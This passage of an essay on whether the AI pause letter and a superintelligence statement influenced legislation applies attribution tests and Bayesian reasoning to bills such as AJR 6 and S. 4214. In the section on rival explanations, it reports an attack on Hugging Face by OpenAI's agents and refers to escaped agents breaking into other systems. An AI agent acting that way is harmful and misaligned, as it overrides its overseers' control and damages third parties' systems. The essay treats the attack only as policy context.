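Party control and resources affect whom congressional committees invite to testify. Ban and colleagues found that when the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities rose by two percentage points, from an average of about 9%, while the share from government agencies fell by 2.6 points. In 1995 Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science. The two committees that had relied on it most then cut their share of research witnesses by at least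 24% relative to the others. A change in the number of expert citations in testimony may therefore reflect a change in whom committees invite. The study does not measure whether the witnesses changed any law.

Only an experiment could largely rule out such explanations. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that matches researchers with congressional offices. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, and in a later randomised trial the programme reportedly affected how legislators used research in bills. It is too late to randomise who hears about the pause letter, but a campaign group that planned to brief 200 legislators could choose at random whom to brief first, then compare the questions and bills from the two groups. To isolate the effect of an open letter, the group would also have to leave the letter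 out of half the briefings.

### Five tests

Without an experiment, a researcher has to piece the answer together from dates, texts and people's accounts.

| Test | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the act follow the statement? | Dates of drafts, announcements and earlier proposals by the same person | Everything since March 2023 follows the pause letter |
| Did wording carry over? | Distinctive phrases, the order of ideas, copied mistakes | Both texts may borrow from an older one |
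| Did the demand survive? | The operative provision, or what the speaker asks for | Other people make the same demand |
| Would the actor have acted anyway? | The actor's record, drafting papers, interviews, similar acts by people who never cite the statement | Sponsors and campaigners both have reasons to shade the truth |
| Did the act have consequences? | Votes, government commitments, spending, later bills | A bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the statement |

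Timing is mostly useful for ruling out influence. For example, given the timing, the pause letter is very unlikely to have produced the British plan for monitoring AI risks that the minister Paul Scully called "aligned" with the letter.

A drafter can quote a letter at length and propose something else, as in S. 4214, or adopt its demand without crediting it. Copied wording is good evidence of where a text came from, but an adopted demand is better evidence that the letter influenced policy, though only if few other people were asking for the same thing.

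A statement influenced an actor only if the actor would not have acted the same way without it, so the other tests matter mainly as evidence on that question. The official document rarely contains the answer. A legislator who had proposed the same measure before the statement came out probably did not need it. If several legislators propose the measure at the same time and only one cites the statement, something else probably prompted them all. Newson and colleagues sensibly suggest asking the policymakers, but a politician who wants to seem independent will play down outside help, and a campaigner will exaggerate it. Dated drafts and emails are more reliable evidence than people's memories.

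The last test measures how much the influence mattered. A letter can persuade a legislator to introduce a resolution that nobody ever votes on.

### How far a citation should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability of influence before seeing the evidence, a the chance of seeing the evidence if there was influence, and b the chance of seeing it if there was none. The new probability is

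p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In an example with invented figures, the pause letter influenced 20 of 100 bills to slow AI development. Of the influenced bills, 90% cite the letter. So do 60% of the others, because a famous letter is useful to anyone who wants to slow AI. That makes 18 influenced bills and 48 others that cite it, so the letter influenced only about 27% of the 66 bills that cite it. In this example, a citation is weak evidence of influence, because finding one raises the probability only from 20% to 27%.

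Copied wording is much stronger evidence than a mention, but it is evidence only that a letter shaped a bill's text. Suppose a letter shaped the text of 20 out of 100 bills, and 10 of those 20 contain distinctive phrases from it. Among the other 80, an average of 2%, or 1.6 bills, contain the same phrases because of coincidence or a shared source. The probability that the letter shaped a bill with those phrases is then 10 / 11.6, or about 86%.

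The 86% applies only to influence on the text. A sponsor who had already decided to propose a moratorium could copy the letter's phrases to save time. If 50% of the sponsors whom the letter persuaded copied from it, and 30% of those who had already decided did the same, finding copied wording would raise the probability that the letter caused the proposal from 20% to only about 29%.

The starting figure matters as well, and people will disagree about it.

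| Probability before the evidence | After a citation | After distinctive copied wording (influence on the text only) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 57% |
| 20% | 27% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 96% |

Copied wording is stronger evidence of influence than a citation. Someone who thought influence very unlikely should still think so after seeing a citation, but copied wording should make almost anyone reconsider where the text came from.

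Evidence of influence is easy to count twice. S. 4214 both names the pause letter and quotes it, but these are not two independent reasons to believe in influence, because a drafter who names the letter will probably quote it too. The same findings in H.R. 9442 add almost no evidence, because the House drafters seem to have copied all of S. 4214.

### The tests applied to five cases

| Official act | Followed the statement? | Wording carried over? | Demand survived? | Would have happened anyway? | Consequences so far |
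|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJR 6, May 2023 | Yes, by six weeks | Extensively, without credit | Largely | Probably not in this form | None recorded |
| UK written questions, March 2023 | Yes, by days | They refer to the letter directly | One asks about a pause | No, because the letter was their subject | Two answers restating policy |
| S. 4214, March 2026 | Yes, by three years and by five months | Quotes both statements | No | Probably | A House copy; both in committee |
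| Lords debate, January 2026 | Yes, by 14 weeks | Loosely, in two speeches | Yes, in several speeches | Unclear | No government position on a moratorium |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Yes, by 11 months | Bill text still to be checked | The prohibition did, without its conditions | Unclear | In committee |

The case for influence is strongest for AJR 6, the California resolution that copied the pause letter without naming it. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Bill Essayli, publicly connected the two. His office's press release *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), issued the day after he introduced the resolution, quotes his call to consult "experts in the tech industry who are sounding the alarm". The release's next paragraph describes the March request by Elon Musk and others for a six-month pause.

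Essayli also said he was alarmed by how fast systems like GPT-4 were developing, so he might have introduced some measure on AI without the letter. But he is very unlikely to have independently chosen a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, so the letter almost certainly influenced him. It hardly influenced the legislature, which referred his resolution to a committee and did not vote on it.

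The test for the two British questions is whether they changed anything in government. Their dependence on the letter is weak evidence of influence, because any question about a text depends on that text. Neither answer announced a new policy, and Scully's attempt to present an existing one as responsive to the letter is an example of justification.

S. 4214 is the clearest case of a citation that probably came after the decision. Sanders had announced the moratorium a month earlier in a speech that cited neither statement. Local restrictions on data centres were also a closer model for the bill than either statement. At the bill's launch, Sanders said more than 100 localities had already passed such restrictions or moratoriums.

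Sanders cited the pause letter at the bill's launch, telling reporters that more than 1,000 experts, including Musk, had asked for a pause and then for a government moratorium. This remark doesn't add to the count, because a press conference is not an official document. It does show that Sanders himself thought the letter would help, and that his staff hadn't included it just to fill out the bill's findings. But it is evidence of how he argued for the bill, and gives little evidence of why he wanted it.

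### Lobbying and AI incidents as rival explanations

Lobbying is the main rival explanation for the Lords debate of January 2026. Both Lord Hunt, who called the debate, and Foster, who cited the superintelligence statement in it, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. ControlAI could have suggested the subject and supplied the arguments even if the Future of Life Institute had never published its statement.

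The statement is also a small part of Foster's speech, and her case would have been nearly as strong without it. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the full text, in which she mentions a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack that used an Anthropic model, a Commonwealth declaration on responsible AI, and Geoffrey Hinton's appearance on *Newsnight* the week before. She answered peers who doubted that a moratorium was practical by citing Demis Hassabis's remark that he would support a halt if everyone else agreed.

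But the statement may have reached her through ControlAI. If its staff used the statement when briefing peers, the lobbying and the statement were parts of the same cause, but if they argued for a moratorium without it, the lobbying is a rival explanation. Dated briefing papers, which ControlAI presumably has, would show whether staff used the statement.

An AI incident is a different kind of rival explanation, because no open letter caused it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders referred to the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when he announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He had already written in August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development. According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, the letter cited the companies' own past promises, recent incidents with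 their models, and the use of AI to develop new viruses.

The order of events supports the view that the incident was the trigger. Sanders's staff knew about the superintelligence statement by March, when they quoted its demand in S. 4214. He proposed a ban at least six months later, after the news had changed but with no change to the statement. The British MP Alex Sobel's bill on superintelligence also appeared in September, although British politicians had been able to read the statement for almost a year.

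The attack explains the timing of Sanders's September proposal better than its content. A senator alarmed by escaped agents might have asked for stricter test environments or for liability when agents break into other companies' systems. A permanent ban on superintelligence is a much bigger step, and the statement had presented his staff with the option of a prohibition. ControlAI's campaign and Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony are other possible sources of the idea. The attack probably determined when he acted, and one or more of these appeals probably suggested the ban, but only the drafting papers could confirm this.

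### Do citations make a demand respectable or decorate a choice?

Supporters of the statements can argue that citations matter even if they rarely cause the bills they appear in. A politician who proposes to halt AI risks looking foolish. That risk is smaller after Nobel laureates and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have signed the same demand, and smaller still once other politicians have quoted it in official documents. Each citation would then make the next one easier, even if the first bill does not pass. This argument is close to Weiss's idea that evidence mostly changes how officials see a problem.

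The blogger lovkush saw the Lords debate this way, writing "I cannot believe this happened" in *A pause on superintelligent AI?* and predicting that people who casually dismiss the concerns would soon be on the fringe. That is one enthusiast's reaction, but the argument depends on this change in attitude. Sanders's record also fits, since he quoted the call for a prohibition in March and proposed one in September.

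There is still little evidence that official citations lend authority to later ones. If they do, later drafters will probably cite the earlier official document, or at least copy from it. The California Assembly's staff credited the Senate's staff, but the bill they were analysing contained no general pause. H.R. 9442 has the same findings as S. 4214, but only because it is a companion bill.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, takes the opposite view of S. 4214. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, she argues that the sponsors "started with the moratorium" and then collected enough different fears to build support for it. On her account, the warnings in the findings were added to justify a choice the sponsors had already made. If they really cared about AI safety, she writes, they would have focused on testing models and making companies more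 transparent, and if electricity bills were the concern, they would have changed how utilities share out costs.

The drafters' extract from the pause letter supports her case more than she claims, because they kept the lines that suit Sanders's politics and cut others. Boswell expects this selective publicity from people who use evidence to support a position they already hold. The February speech also puts the moratorium before the citations, as Omaar suggests.

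Her other arguments are weaker. She accuses Sanders of inconsistency because he calls technology billionaires untrustworthy and then relies on their warnings. But it is reasonable to distrust a seller's praise of his product and still take him seriously when he says it is dangerous, since the admission could reduce his sales. She could reply that such warnings are a form of advertising, and Axios notes that some people regard talk of an AI apocalypse as hype for the industry. That reply works less well for Hinton and Bengio, whom the bill also cites. S. 4214 also addresses safety, since government review of AI products is one of its conditions for ending the moratorium.

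A poor fit between a bill's reasons and its remedy also doesn't prove which came first. Sanders may sincerely believe that limiting data centres is the only enforceable way for Congress to slow AI, and that each fear in the findings is a good reason to do it.

Opponents of the September bill do not seem to have found the cause more respectable. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, said that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative" and that a ban would give China an advantage. But professional opponents are probably the least likely to change their minds. Better evidence would be a legislator who had ignored or dismissed the idea of a halt and later supported one, giving the statement or an official citation of it as a reason. None of the documents in the count contains an example.

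Omaar's reading of S. 4214 is better supported, because the timing and the selective quotation are both evidence for it. Even if Sanders used the quotations only as decoration, they could still help a later bill, for example by giving another senator the confidence to propose a real pause two years later.

### Influence that leaves no citation

Counting only citations can also miss real influence. Newson and colleagues found documents that quoted research findings without naming the source. In other cases, officials consulted researchers or commissioned reviews but left the research out of the final text. Of the documents, 28% were not publicly available, and Newson's team obtained them only by asking the health ministry. The team did not look for briefings to ministers or the cabinet.

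Something similar could easily have happened with the pause letter. A minister might have read it in March 2023 and moved money into AI safety research because of it, without mentioning the letter outside the department. That would be more influence than AJR 6 had, but a search for mentions would find nothing. The change Weiss describes in how officials see a problem is especially hard to trace, because people often forget where they first came across an idea.

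Bayes' rule also gives the probability of influence when a bill doesn't cite the letter. If 90% of influenced bills and 60% of the others cite it, a missing citation lowers the probability from 20% to about 6%. But if sponsors rarely credit open letters, and only 30% of influenced bills and 20% of the others contain a citation, a missing citation lowers the probability only to about 18%.

The second set of figures is probably more accurate for press releases. The press releases for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relied on the companies' own promises, so the sponsors had good reason to leave out the superintelligence statement even if it gave them the idea for the ban.

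A researcher looking for hidden influence can compare texts for uncredited wording, interview staff and ask for internal papers. The British answers of April 2023 are a promising place to start because they were probably based on a shared briefing, which a freedom-of-information request could ask for. The briefing might show whether anyone in government seriously considered a pause before ministers avoided the question.

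Anyone who claims that a letter had hidden influence still has to produce evidence like that briefing. If official documents count as proof of influence whether or not they cite the letter, no evidence could show that the letter failed.
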